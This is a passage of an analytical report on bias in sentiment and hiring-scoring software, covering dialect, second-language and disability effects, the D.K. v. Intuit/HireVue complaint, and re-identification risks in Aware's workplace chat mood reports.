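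Among the posts that passed this check and whose back-translation native speakers had judged natural, Gemma-3, the most consistent model, changed its sentiment label with the dialect in 13% of cases. Llama-3.1-70B, the least consistent, did so in 48%. Part of the 48% reflects general instability, because Llama-3.1-70B often changed its label even between two African American English versions of the same post. The most consistent models are therefore a better guide to the effect of dialect itself.

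For a separate classifier trained on tweets, the paper reports which version of a post got the more negative label. This classifier labeled 3,245 of the 17,479 posts differently in the two dialects, and in 2,154 of these, about two-thirds, the African American English version got the more negative label. It called 19% of the African American English posts positive, against 25% of the translations. If an employer counted negative, neutral and positive labels as -1, 0 and 1, the average would be -0.29 for the African American English posts and -0.21 for the translations. Some of that difference may come from the translator, for example if it toned down swearing.

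These results do not show whether the gap is closing. Gemma-3 was much more consistent than the older Llama-3.1-70B, but so was Phi-3, which was released before both. To measure progress, researchers would need to run the same test on successive models from one developer. All six models are also older than the leading systems of late 2026.

### Borrowed words from French, Spanish and Italian

People writing in English as a second language tend to choose cognates, words that resemble those in their first language. A French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue", and a German speaker "weariness". *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa, 2019) examines whether this habit affects scores from four free tools that rely on word lists: VADER, Afinn, TextBlob and SentimentR.

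Their Cognate Equity Evaluation Corpus adapts the template sentences from the 2018 test of 219 systems. Each sentence has the form "Talking about [object] made me feel [emotion]". The researchers filled the first gap with either a cognate, such as "deficit", or a common synonym, such as "shortage", and the second with one of 40 emotion words. They used 292 word pairs for French, 32 for Spanish and 45 for Italian, which produced 29,520 sentences.

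SentimentR scored the two words differently in 133 of the 292 French pairs, while TextBlob did so in about 20. For Spanish, SentimentR scored the words differently in 6 of the 32 pairs and TextBlob in none. No tool showed bias for Italian, because none of the words in those pairs was on any of the lists. Sentences with French cognates tended to get more extreme scores, whether positive or negative. The software could therefore rate a French speaker's complaint as more negative than a colleague's, and their praise as more positive.

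The experiment measures bias against the writer and tests sentiment itself, but no second-language writer wrote the sentences. They are grammatically correct and differ in one noun, so the study does not test errors such as "I am not agree", missing articles or unusual word order, any of which could matter more in a real survey comment. It also provides little evidence about language models, which do not look words up in a fixed list.

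### Words for disability, illness and age

Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023), in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, tested how four widely used sentiment classifiers score sentences that simply mention a condition. They took 93 stigmatised conditions from psychology research, including deafness, depression, cancer, poverty, old age and a criminal record, and compared them with 29 non-stigmatised conditions, such as being healthy or having a college degree. They put each condition into two plain sentences of the form "They are people who have depression".

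The classifiers labelled "They are people" neutral or positive. When the sentence named a condition, they labelled 69 of the 93 stigmatised conditions negative more than half the time, compared with 3 of the 29 non-stigmatised ones. All four classifiers labelled "They are people who are completely deaf" negative. They did the same for people without a high school education and, more surprisingly, for "Caucasian", so a negative label from all four does not always reflect a stigma.

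The total of 69 mixes different kinds of error. The list includes lung cancer and sex offenders, and a classifier might label those sentences negative because they mention something bad, which doesn't imply contempt for the person. The result for deafness is harder to defend. Two of the classifiers also had to label every sentence positive or negative. But this does not explain the overall pattern, because the two classifiers that had a neutral option still labelled stigmatised conditions negative more often, by 51 and 58 percentage points.

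Mei and colleagues used sentiment scores to test for bias about the people mentioned in a text. At work, the person mentioned is often the writer. An employee who writes "I'm deaf, and the weekly meeting now has captions" is reporting an improvement, but the word "deaf" may lower the score. Coworkers who don't need to mention their hearing do not face this risk. The size of the effect in longer, first-person comments is unknown because the test sentences contained almost nothing except the condition.

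A follow-up study, *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025), tested three small language models on decisions instead of sentiment. It used 10,360 questions about everyday situations, such as whether to hire a candidate with a given condition. The share of biased answers ranged from 11% for demographic traits such as old age to 60% for conditions that people perceive as threatening, such as a criminal record. The researchers suggest that developers may have concentrated on the groups that bias tests usually cover. If so, a good result for race or age is weak evidence of how a model treats someone with a less commonly tested condition.

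Earlier sentiment tools also showed age bias. In a 2018 study described by Zhiltsova and colleagues, Díaz and colleagues ran 15 tools on sentences containing words such as "old" or "young", then swapped each word for its opposite. They also tested words that only suggest a person's age. They traced at least part of the bias to the labels in the training data. Like Mei and colleagues, they tested sentiment and bias about the people mentioned in a text, but such bias could also affect writers who mention their own age, such as an employee who writes "I'm too old for night shifts".

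### What the fixes achieve and what they cost

#### Changing the word list or the training data

Zhiltsova and colleagues corrected the word lists by giving each cognate the same weight as its synonym. The gap disappeared for Spanish, and for French in sentences about anger, fear and sadness. It remained in some French sentences about joy, partly because SentimentR splits two-word synonyms such as "dress shop" and scores each word separately. The researchers retested the same word pairs they had used to edit the lists, so the result does not show that the tools would treat other words fairly. The method also requires a new list for each first language. A cognate and its synonym can differ slightly in meaning, so giving them equal weights can remove a real difference.

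Removing examples from the training data can also help. Díaz and colleagues built two classifiers and found that leaving out tweets with age-related words considerably reduced the bias. But a classifier trained this way has seen no examples of how people use those words, including in complaints about age discrimination.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which adding dialect examples, the more obvious remedy, made models less accurate on standard English. The paper compares a light form of retraining on African American English text with a method called activation steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. To do the steering, the researchers calculated the average difference between these numbers for the two dialects, then added part of that difference back while the model was running. The table shows how often each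 model labelled the two versions of a post differently.

| Model | Unchanged | After light retraining | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Mistral | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 22% | 14% |
| Phi-3 | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 45% | 43% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 44% | 35% |

Steering helped every model more than retraining did, but even the best results left about one post in seven with a label that depended on dialect. The side effects were mostly small. A common measure of how well a model predicts standard English worsened by less than 5% in five models, though by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by 2.5 percentage points at most. The greater obstacle is that steering requires control of a model's internal calculations, which an employer renting a closed model does not have. Higher agreement between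 the two versions also does not prove that the labels are correct, since a model could give both the same wrong label.

Kondapally and colleagues instead trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Instructing the model to be fair reduced bias in most cases, though the results varied from run to run.

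#### Recruiting annotators from the group

Annotators who speak a dialect can correct labels that outsiders got wrong. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used only African American annotators fluent in the dialect to label tweets with many of its features. The researchers used these labels to measure errors in existing software, so the study doesn't show how much retraining on better labels would reduce those errors. The main difficulty is finding and paying enough qualified annotators. A company with staff in 30 countries might need to recruit a separate panel for each major language group.

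#### Rewriting text into standard English

An employer could translate every comment into standard English before scoring it. With the tweet-trained classifier described above, this would have changed the label of 19% of the posts, raising it about twice as often as lowering it. The Gemini model used for translation failed to produce usable output for only 16 of 17,495 tweets, but its safety filter caused ten of those failures and could also block a survey comment that describes harassment.

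*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that this approach erases the dialect without removing the bias against it, and cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. The objection is strongest when software changes text that other people will read. If the rewritten version is used only for scoring and the manager reads the original, accuracy is the more serious concern. A program that mistranslates "bad" will pass the error on to the scorer, and the employer will have to test two programs instead of one.

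#### Blocking biased requests

Some developers offer filters, known as guardrail models, that screen requests before a language model answers them. Gueorguieva and Caliskan calculated that IBM's filter would reduce biased answers from 24.6% to 14.2%, Mistral's from 32.9% to 25.1%, and Meta's from 33.5% to 32.1%. These figures assume that a blocked question counts as an unbiased answer. In a staff survey, a blocked comment would get no score, so the results could leave out employees who mention a disability or illness. The filters also rarely identified what was wrong with the questions they blocked. Meta's flagged only 44 of the 10,360 questions as hateful.

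#### Adjusting scores by group

Another option is to calibrate scores separately for each group, by measuring how far the software underrates the group and adding that amount back. The experiments above did not measure this fix, but arithmetic shows its main weakness. Suppose a tool scores one in five comments from second-language staff 0.20 too low and scores the rest correctly. The group's average is then 0.04 too low. Adding 0.04 to every comment corrects the average, but leaves the misread comments 0.16 too low and makes all the others 0.04 too high. This may be acceptable for a chart comparing departments, but it does little for an individual whose comment the software misread.

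The employer must also know each writer's group, which staff may not want to disclose. In hiring and promotion, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race, sex, religion or national origin.

### Telling real unhappiness from a scoring error

A gap in average sentiment scores does not prove that the software is biased, because the lower-scoring group may be less happy. For example, deaf employees who cannot follow meetings and migrant workers who always get the night shift have reason to complain. The software may also be biased when the averages are equal, since it could be overrating the comments of an unhappy group.

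*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* found that software detected more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with a higher proportion of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation alone doesn't show whether people there were angrier or the software misread them.

Human ratings can help separate the two explanations. The researchers collected labels for 875 tweets. Among the tweets in which annotators saw no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion recognition model for text, wrongly detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. A real difference in how often people are angry would not produce this gap, because the comparison excludes tweets that annotators considered angry. However, only African American annotators labelled the tweets with many dialect features, so if they were less inclined than the other annotators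 to call a tweet angry, this would account for part of the gap.

An employer can run the same check on its own survey. Readers who know the dialect or first language rate a sample of comments without seeing the software's scores, and the employer compares the size and direction of the software's errors in each group. If some readers rate comments from both groups, the employer can also see whether the readers apply different standards.

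Many staff surveys ask for a numerical rating as well as a comment, which makes an easier comparison possible. Suppose first-language staff rate their job 7 out of 10 on average and their comments have an average sentiment score of 0.62, while second-language staff average 6 and 0.48. The gap in comment scores is 0.14. If comment scores generally rise by 0.06 for each extra point on the job rating, the difference in satisfaction explains 0.06 of the gap. The remaining 0.08 is a difference between people who report equal satisfaction, which gives the employer reason to suspect the software.

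Job ratings are an imperfect check on the software's scores, since people from some cultures avoid the ends of a scale, and a comment may be about the canteen while the rating is about the whole job. An employer can therefore use the ratings to find suspicious gaps between them and the software's scores, then have human readers check the comments. If second-language staff also give lower ratings, and readers who share their first language agree with the software about the comments, the low scores are probably right, and raising them would hide a real complaint.

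## A deaf employee's automated promotion interview at Intuit

In March 2025, a deaf Pawnee woman known only as D.K. accused the financial software company Intuit of refusing her a promotion because of her disability and race. She had recorded her interview on a platform made by HireVue, a US company that sells video interviews and software to score them. Her lawyers argue that the software probably gave her a lower score because it misheard her. HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI scoring.

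HireVue's interview software scores language in general, and sentiment may be only one factor in the score. The company has described its method in enough detail to show how a speech recognition error could lower an applicant's score, whether or not this happened to D.K.

### Her record and the call software

The account of D.K.'s employment consists of allegations in the *Complaint of Discrimination*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and three partners filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

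D.K. uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. She began seasonal work at Intuit in late 2019, answering questions from customers using its tax software. Intuit refused her request for a human captioner to type what callers said. She relied on automatic captions instead, and customers rated her highly.

Intuit used software to check how closely its agents followed a script on calls, and D.K.'s score on this measure was unexpectedly low. She learned in a meeting with her manager that the software was not recognising all her words, so it recorded departures from the script that she had not made. Her supervisors told her they could not measure this more accurately. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. Her overall ratings stayed high, and she received a bonus every year.

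A script check compares words, so each misheard word can count against the agent. This part of the complaint depends least on guesses about HireVue, because D.K. says Intuit staff discussed the fault with her at the time. If her account is right, Intuit knew years before the interview that speech recognition could misjudge her, and it responded to the error by changing her job instead of discarding the measurement.

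In 2021, Intuit promoted D.K. to a role helping lead a team of about 400 tax associates. She held the role for three seasons, and her supervisors praised her communication. She also joined the company's accessibility team, where she warned its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. heard nothing more.

### The interview and the feedback

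In spring 2024, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager, with her manager's encouragement. On 21 June, Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview, in which a recorded interviewer asks questions and the applicant records answers. She again asked for human captioning. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She used the automatic captions in her web browser, which had more mistakes, especially with complicated words. She did not ask to skip the interview because she feared this would hurt her chances.

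Most of the dozen or so video questions were about handling management problems, such as an employee who arrives late. The assessment, which also included written and multiple-choice questions, took her about three hours. Intuit rejected her on 13 August. Six weeks later, she received an e-mail advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", adapt her communication style to different audiences and "practice active listening". In an article for the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. called the advice about listening "deeply offensive".

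Bad captions would have harmed her differently from a bad transcript. They may lead an applicant to misread a question and give a good answer to a different one, which would earn a low score even if it were transcribed perfectly.

### Whether software scored the interview

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint rested on "an inaccurate assumption about the technology used in the interview". He said Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. In the statements HR Dive reported, neither company explained why D.K. found no subtitles.

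The complaint contains no score. The e-mail's return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe that HireVue's software had generated the feedback. She asked Intuit for her personnel file in October 2024, but Intuit had sent her only a few documents by the time of the complaint.

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), which describes the company's scoring methods, includes a rating scale for communication that covers conciseness, attentive listening and tailoring a message to the audience. D.K.'s feedback mentioned all three. The feedback could have come from automated scoring or from a person, because HireVue recommends that employers give the same scales to human reviewers.

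Other details fit HireVue's denial better. HireVue's example of an AI-scored assessment has four to six video questions and two or three games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. D.K.'s was much longer and, as she describes it, had no games. But employers can configure the product, so the difference proves little. HireVue also says that applicants see a consent notice before any AI scoring. The complaint does not mention a notice, but whether D.K. saw one would matter if this was already HireVue's practice in 2024.

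If HireVue is right, the claim that its algorithm marked D.K. down fails. The claim about captions would still stand, because US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants unless doing so would cause undue hardship. A human reviewer could also have marked her down for her accent.

No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026. Public Justice, one group representing D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. According to *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, an account of the case by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the agencies first investigate whether there is cause to find discrimination and may then try to broker a settlement. D.K. can ask for permission to sue even if they find no cause.

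In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) raised similar concerns about another vendor when it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions, but it also covers the company's AI video interviews.

### From speech to score

The ACLU and HireVue give similar descriptions of the scoring process. First, speech recognition software from Rev.ai transcribes the recorded answer. Next, a language model converts the text into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. HireVue built this model from RoBERTa, an open model developed by Facebook, and has tuned a version for each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability or communication. Finally, a statistical model turns the numbers into a competency score.

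HireVue trained the final model on scores from about 60 trained raters. Two or three of them rated each interview answer on five-level scales from "novice" to "expert". The software scores a new answer by predicting how such raters would score it. The recruiter then receives a report comparing the applicant with everyone else who took the assessment for that job.

None of these stages produces a valence score. In a 2026 guide for employers, HireVue says that none of its products analyses facial expressions or emotions, and that its interview scoring also ignores body language and tone of voice. (A separate product, AI Interviewer, does score fluency and pronunciation when it assesses English proficiency.)

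Sentiment can still affect the result indirectly. To find out what drives a score, HireVue removes phrases from answers and checks how the score changes. The phrase "handle change very easily" had a large effect on the adaptability score. It is relevant to adaptability but also upbeat, and the method doesn't require the software to separate relevance from positive tone.

HireVue's guide also says that interview scoring does not consider accent, because it works only on text. This is true of the second and third stages, but an accent can change which words the first stage transcribes, and the later stages cannot correct for that.

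### How transcription errors reach the score

Suppose an applicant says "I was never late" but the transcript reads "I was late". A word list that gives "late" a weight of -2 and reverses the sign after "never" would score the spoken sentence +2 and the transcript -2. HireVue's language model does not use a word list, but it too would receive a statement that the applicant was unreliable. It might recover the meaning if the next sentence were "My manager gave me an award for it", but many answers contain no such clue.

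The ACLU cites a study by Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting every other word wrong on average (a word error rate of about 50%). The complaint also says such systems do significantly worse for non-white speakers, but gives no figure. One of the studies it cites, by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), measured average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems.

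HireVue's own tests of Rev.ai produced much lower word error rates. The average for English in the United States was below 10%, and the rates for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants were all between 7% and 10%. Other services it tested had rates of 15% to 30% for the same groups. If these results hold in practice, the racial gap is much smaller with Rev.ai than in the older research. However, D.K. is deaf and Indigenous, and HireVue gives no figure for either group. The 50% figure comes from other systems, so Rev.ai's rate for deaf speakers could be considerably lower.

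The risk of a reversed meaning rises quickly with the error rate. Suppose an answer's meaning depends on three words, such as "not" or "never", and the software has the same independent chance of getting each word wrong. With an error rate of 8%, the chance that it gets at least one of the three wrong is 22%. At 50%, the chance is 88%. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster and a wrong word does not always reverse the meaning.

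Later stages can add their own errors. The ACLU cites two of the experiments on dialect and stigmatised conditions described earlier, which found bias in general language models, including some related to HireVue's, but neither tested HireVue's tuned versions. If those versions kept the bias, an applicant who mentioned being deaf could lose points for that word even with a perfect transcript. The final stage imitates raters who gave low communication scores to disorganised answers, and a garbled transcript makes an answer look disorganised.

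Suppose an applicant gives five answers that each deserve 4 out of 5. Transcription errors lower the scores of two answers by one point each, and a reference to deafness lowers a third by half a point. The average falls from 4 to 3.5. HireVue says most applicants' scores normally cluster around the middle. A drop of this size there could put an applicant behind many others. Transcription errors can also raise a score, for example by deleting an embarrassing admission, but a badly garbled answer is more likely to lose points than gain them.

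If HireVue's software detects too little content in an answer, including when it cannot recognise unclear speech, it leaves the answer unscored and flags it for a person to review. This could protect some deaf applicants, but speech recognition can also produce a long, inaccurate transcript, and HireVue does not say whether that would trigger a review. Applicants can also opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter rate them on the same scale. That helps only those who realise that the software may transcribe their speech wrongly and who trust that opting out will not count against them.

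HireVue could measure how automated transcription affects deaf applicants' scores by having people transcribe interviews with a sample of them, then scoring both the human and the machine transcripts. Any consistent difference in scores would come from speech recognition, because everything else would be the same.

### The facial analysis HireVue dropped

HireVue's interview software once analysed around 25,000 data points per assessment, including voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speaking pace, according to an old HireVue help page. EPIC's *In re HireVue* reports that the company said facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

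In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC argued that the assessments were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law, it also alleged that the algorithms were "secret—even to HireVue itself, in some cases", and that applicants therefore could not give informed consent.

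HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) dates the start of the change to March 2020. HireVue (2021) said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. EPIC (2021) noted that the company had also acknowledged the public outcry. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to defend an unpopular feature that barely improves its predictions.

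On the same day, HireVue released an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one assessment, for early-career candidates, as a representative case. SHRM reports that other vendors also stopped analysing faces or voices and now score only word choice.

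Dropping facial analysis should help people whose expressions the software misread. But the interview score now depends entirely on the transcript, so speech recognition errors matter more.

### The case for automated scoring

The main argument for automated interviews is consistency. Every applicant for a job gets the same questions, and the same model scores all the answers. HireVue contrasts this with human interviewers, whose judgements vary with personal preferences and even the time of day. Applicants can also record their answers when it suits them, and employers can let them retry a question.

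Some of these benefits do not require AI. An employer can ask everyone the same questions and give human raters a written scale, as HireVue recommends for applicants who opt out. The software costs less and always gives the same transcript the same score. Even trained people often disagree. While building its training data, HireVue rescored or removed answers on which its raters differed widely.

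HireVue's main evidence of accuracy is an average correlation of 0.69 between the software's scores and those of expert raters, from a study of 99,411 evaluated answers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about how answers compare, and 0 would mean no relationship. The software's scores account for about 48% of the variation in the human ratings (0.69 squared). HireVue says this matches or exceeds published results for similar systems, citing a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* by Liff and colleagues, who included HireVue staff.

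The correlation measures agreement with raters, not success in the job. If the raters were poor judges of who would make a good manager, software could match their ratings perfectly and still give high scores to the wrong candidates. HireVue notes that employers can later compare interview results with new hires' job performance, but its statement gives no correlation between the two.

A high average correlation can also hide failure for a small group. Suppose the correlation is 0.70 for 99% of applicants and zero for the remaining 1%. The weighted average is still 0.69. The correlation within a group also stays the same if every score in it drops by the same amount. If the software took one point off every deaf applicant's score, it could still rank deaf applicants in the same order as the human raters did.

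Before an employer uses a model, HireVue separately tests it for group differences, using the four-fifths rule and other statistical checks, and adjusts it if one group passes at a much lower rate. HireVue also trains its models to reduce score differences between groups. Its statement describes these checks for gender, age and race or ethnicity, but gives no results for disability. A statistical check for deaf applicants would be difficult because an employer may have few of them and may not know who they are.

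For disabled applicants, HireVue relies more on individual arrangements. HireVue says on a help page that an automated solution is "not always appropriate" and recommends that a person decide what each applicant needs. The employer makes that decision, so a good policy at HireVue cannot help applicants whose employer refuses their request.

### How human raters react to negative answers

Automated scoring should be judged against what people would do instead. *Exploring the Implementation of AI in Early Onset Interviews* (Lal and Benkraouda, 2024) compared software with two hiring managers to see whether an applicant's tone affected their ratings of the applicant's knowledge.

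Lal built an interviewing program around a ChatGPT model and played ten candidates, using a synthetic voice so that they all sounded alike. Each candidate had to work out 49 × 54. The candidates showed five levels of knowledge, from no understanding to a quick and correct answer, with one optimistic candidate and one harsh, negative candidate at each level. The program rated each candidate from 1 to 5. Two managers, each with at least ten years' experience in human resources, then rated the same interviews from the transcripts.

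| Rater | Average for positive candidates | Average for negative candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.22 | 3.48 | -0.26 |
| Managers | 3.84 | 2.20 | 1.64 |

The two sets of candidates had the same levels of knowledge, so ratings based on knowledge alone should have averaged the same for both. The managers rated the positive candidates much higher, while the software slightly favoured the negative ones. The most knowledgeable negative candidate received 5 from the software and only 3 from the managers. The managers also gave 3 to a cheerful candidate who knew nothing about the problem.

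The paper's main result, a 41.2% reduction in sentiment bias, is wrong. The paper gives the total gap between the managers and the software as 2.06 points, but its ratings produce 1.90. The 41.2% appears to come from dividing 2.06 by the five points of the scale, which would not measure a reduction in bias even with the correct total. The differences in the table offer a more direct comparison. The effect of tone was 1.64 points for the managers and 0.26 points in the opposite direction for the software.

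Ten interviews and two managers from one company are too few to show how recruiters generally behave. Lal also wrote the candidates' answers knowing what the experiment was meant to test. The program received detailed instructions to rate knowledge, but the paper does not say whether the managers did. If they thought they were judging whom to hire, marking down a harsh candidate may have been reasonable, since colleagues would have to work with them. The experiment therefore shows that human ratings can depend heavily on tone, but not that software is generally fairer. Because every candidate had the same clear synthetic voice, the experiment also could not reveal the speech recognition problem at the centre of D.K.'s complaint.

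Unlike Lal's program, HireVue's software learned to score answers from human ratings. If HireVue's raters had reacted to tone as these two managers did, the software would have learned to mark down negative answers. HireVue trained its raters and held regular discussions to keep their scoring consistent, but consistent raters can still share a preference for cheerful answers. The company could check for this by having both its raters and its software score pairs of answers with the same content, one worded positively and the other negatively.

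## Aware and the scoring of workplace chat

Employers can run sentiment software on the messages employees send each other on Slack or Microsoft Teams. Unlike job applicants, who know that someone will judge their answers, these employees are usually writing for their colleagues. The best-documented product for this kind of passive listening is Aware, from a company of the same name in Columbus, Ohio. Aware said its mood reports covered groups and left out names. However, someone can still use simple arithmetic to work out one person's score from such reports, and if the software misreads how a group writes, management gets a false picture of everyone in that group.

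### What Aware sold in 2024

Field's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, which CNBC published in February 2024, named seven large employers that Aware counted as customers: Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca. Only Delta and AstraZeneca answered CNBC's questions, and only Delta confirmed using Aware to track sentiment. Delta said it followed trends and sentiment to gather feedback from employees and others, and also used Aware to keep legal records. AstraZeneca said it used Aware's investigation tool but did not monitor sentiment or toxicity. Aware said that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks used its technology for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of its business.

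Aware held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees, and it trained its models on clients' data. When a client signed up for the analytics tool, the models took about two weeks to learn the company's normal patterns of emotion so they could later detect anything unusual. Jeff Schumann, Aware's co-founder and chief executive, said that if sentiment at a bank jumped within 20 minutes, the software could show the bank what staff were talking about.

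Clients could also add details such as each employee's age, location, division, tenure or job function, and compare groups. In Schumann's example, a client might learn that staff over 40 in one part of the United States disliked a policy change because of its cost, while everyone else liked it.

Aware's undated product sheet, *Microsoft Teams Business Use Cases*, describes software that read private one-to-one chats as well as open channels, noted which messages people had edited or deleted, and labelled messages for sentiment and toxic speech. Aware trained the sentiment model on anonymised workplace messages that people had labelled. The company claimed the model was three times more accurate than leading alternatives and matched human scorers.

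Training on short workplace messages is better than training on product reviews, for the same reason that retraining helped with programmers' use of "kill". But the sheet includes no test results by dialect, first language or disability, and matching human scorers doesn't protect against unfair scores if the scorers themselves misread a dialect.

### Group reports and named individuals

Schumann said the analytics tool could not flag individual names. Aware's separate tool for eDiscovery, the legal term for searching electronic records for evidence, was able to flag them. A client chose a category of "extreme risk" for the models to detect, such as violent threats, bullying or, at a bank, suspected insider trading. The client could also add rules to catch particular phrases. When a message matched, the tool could give the employee's name to someone the client had designated, for example in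 human resources.

That division has since become less clear. Mimecast, an e-mail security company, bought Aware on 14 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024). Mimecast's announcement promised continued support for Aware's customers and presented the purchase as a way to manage "human risk", which includes staff errors and misuse of access. Schumann, who had earlier told CNBC about reading employee sentiment in real time, called humans "the greatest risk to any business".

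In January 2026, a UK government purchasing catalogue still listed Aware Search & Discover, with a product sheet by Mimecast (2024). The tool lets security, legal and personnel investigators filter messages by user and by negative, positive or neutral sentiment. An investigator could combine the two filters to list every message from one employee that the software had scored as negative. Employers can restrict who has access. The sheet does not mention mood reports on groups, so Mimecast may have stopped selling them.

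Proofpoint, which CNBC listed among Aware's competitors, is also extending its investigation software to retrieve e-mails and Teams messages directly from Microsoft 365, so employers won't have to archive them first. In *Proofpoint expands AI investigations into Microsoft 365*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the connection was due in the last quarter of 2026.

An employer can also introduce a tool to report on groups and later use it to track individuals. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Barclays that measured how long employees worked at their desks. Managers first received anonymised figures, but Barclays later had the software track individuals. Staff who agree to group reporting therefore need to know whether the employer can change the settings later.

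### How an average can reveal one person's score

Suppose a dashboard shows a team's average sentiment on a scale from -1 to 1. Six people average 0.40, then one leaves and the remaining five average 0.52. The six scores added up to 6 × 0.40 = 2.40 and the five add up to 5 × 0.52 = 2.60, so the person who left scored 2.40 - 2.60 = -0.20. The manager has learned that this person's messages were negative on balance, although the dashboard never showed an individual score.

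The answer is exact only if the other five people's scores stayed the same between the two reports. If their average had risen by 0.04, the leaver's true score would have been 0, and the manager would have drawn a false conclusion about a former employee who may need a reference.

A common safeguard is a minimum group size. The dashboard might show averages only for groups of five or more, which stops a manager from selecting a "group" of one. But the manager can still calculate one person's score from the averages for six people and for five of those six, because both groups meet the minimum. A minimum of ten has the same flaw when a team shrinks from 11 to ten.

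The subtraction can work even if nobody leaves. Suppose a department of 12 people averages 0.30. The manager filters for staff under 50, which leaves 11 people with an average of 0.36. The one older employee must have scored 12 × 0.30 - 11 × 0.36 = -0.36. Both averages come from the same set of messages, so a change of mood between reports cannot distort the result.

Larger groups help if the dashboard also rounds its figures. With averages rounded to two decimal places, the older employee's score of -0.36 could be off by up to 0.115, so it is still clearly negative. In a department of 100, the error could reach almost 1.0, which is half the width of the scale. A stronger safeguard is to withhold the average for any group that differs by only a few people from a group whose average is already shown. The employer could also fix the groups in advance and allow no other filters, but free comparison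 between groups was part of what Aware offered.

Each extra filter makes the groups smaller. Aware's typical customer had about 30,000 employees. If such a company has 40 locations, 15 job functions and five age bands, each combination contains ten people on average. Adding four bands for length of service reduces the average to 2.5.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that the idea of anonymisation or aggregation as a cure for privacy problems was "entirely debunked". Field supports this with a study of the 1990 US census, which found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. The 87% does not apply to Aware's reports, because the study dealt with records of individuals and a mood chart need not contain birth dates. Averages can protect people well when the groups are large and fixed, but may not when managers can filter them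 freely.

### When the software misreads a whole group

Averaging shrinks random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the software's errors on single messages are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.40. Over 10,000 messages, they will typically shift the average by only 0.004. If the software also scores every message from one group 0.08 too low, that group's average will still be about 0.08 too low. A manager who would question one strange score may trust a chart based on 10,000 messages, even though it has the same bias.

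A gap of 0.08 is plausible because it matches the dialect gap calculated earlier for the tweet-trained classifier. A similar error in workplace chat could lead management to believe that a warehouse's staff are discontented when they are as content as everyone else. Management might then replace a good supervisor or dismiss the staff's next genuine complaint as more of the same discontent.

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and miss real unhappiness. Some miss emotions that men express, so a mostly male maintenance crew could look calm on the dashboard when its members are in distress.

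The software can correct some of these errors by learning what is normal. If it compares the warehouse only with its own past, a constant error of 0.08 affects both figures and cancels out. The error does not cancel out when management compares one group with another, as in Schumann's example of staff over 40. The software also treats whatever it finds in the first two weeks as normal. If the night shift was already miserable then, its later messages will look normal until its mood changes.

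Errors that depend on the topic do not cancel out. If deaf employees start mentioning their deafness more often, for whatever reason, a classifier that scores the word "deaf" as negative could show their mood falling.

A group report also makes these mistakes harder to discover. Someone warned over a misread message has a reason to object, but members of a misread group may never learn that a report about them exists. The scores are also harder to check than those from a staff survey, where people expect their comments to be read and often give a numerical rating as well. Chat messages have no rating, so the employer would need people who know the dialect to read private conversations, which many staff would find more intrusive than the software.

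### Whether monitored staff write differently

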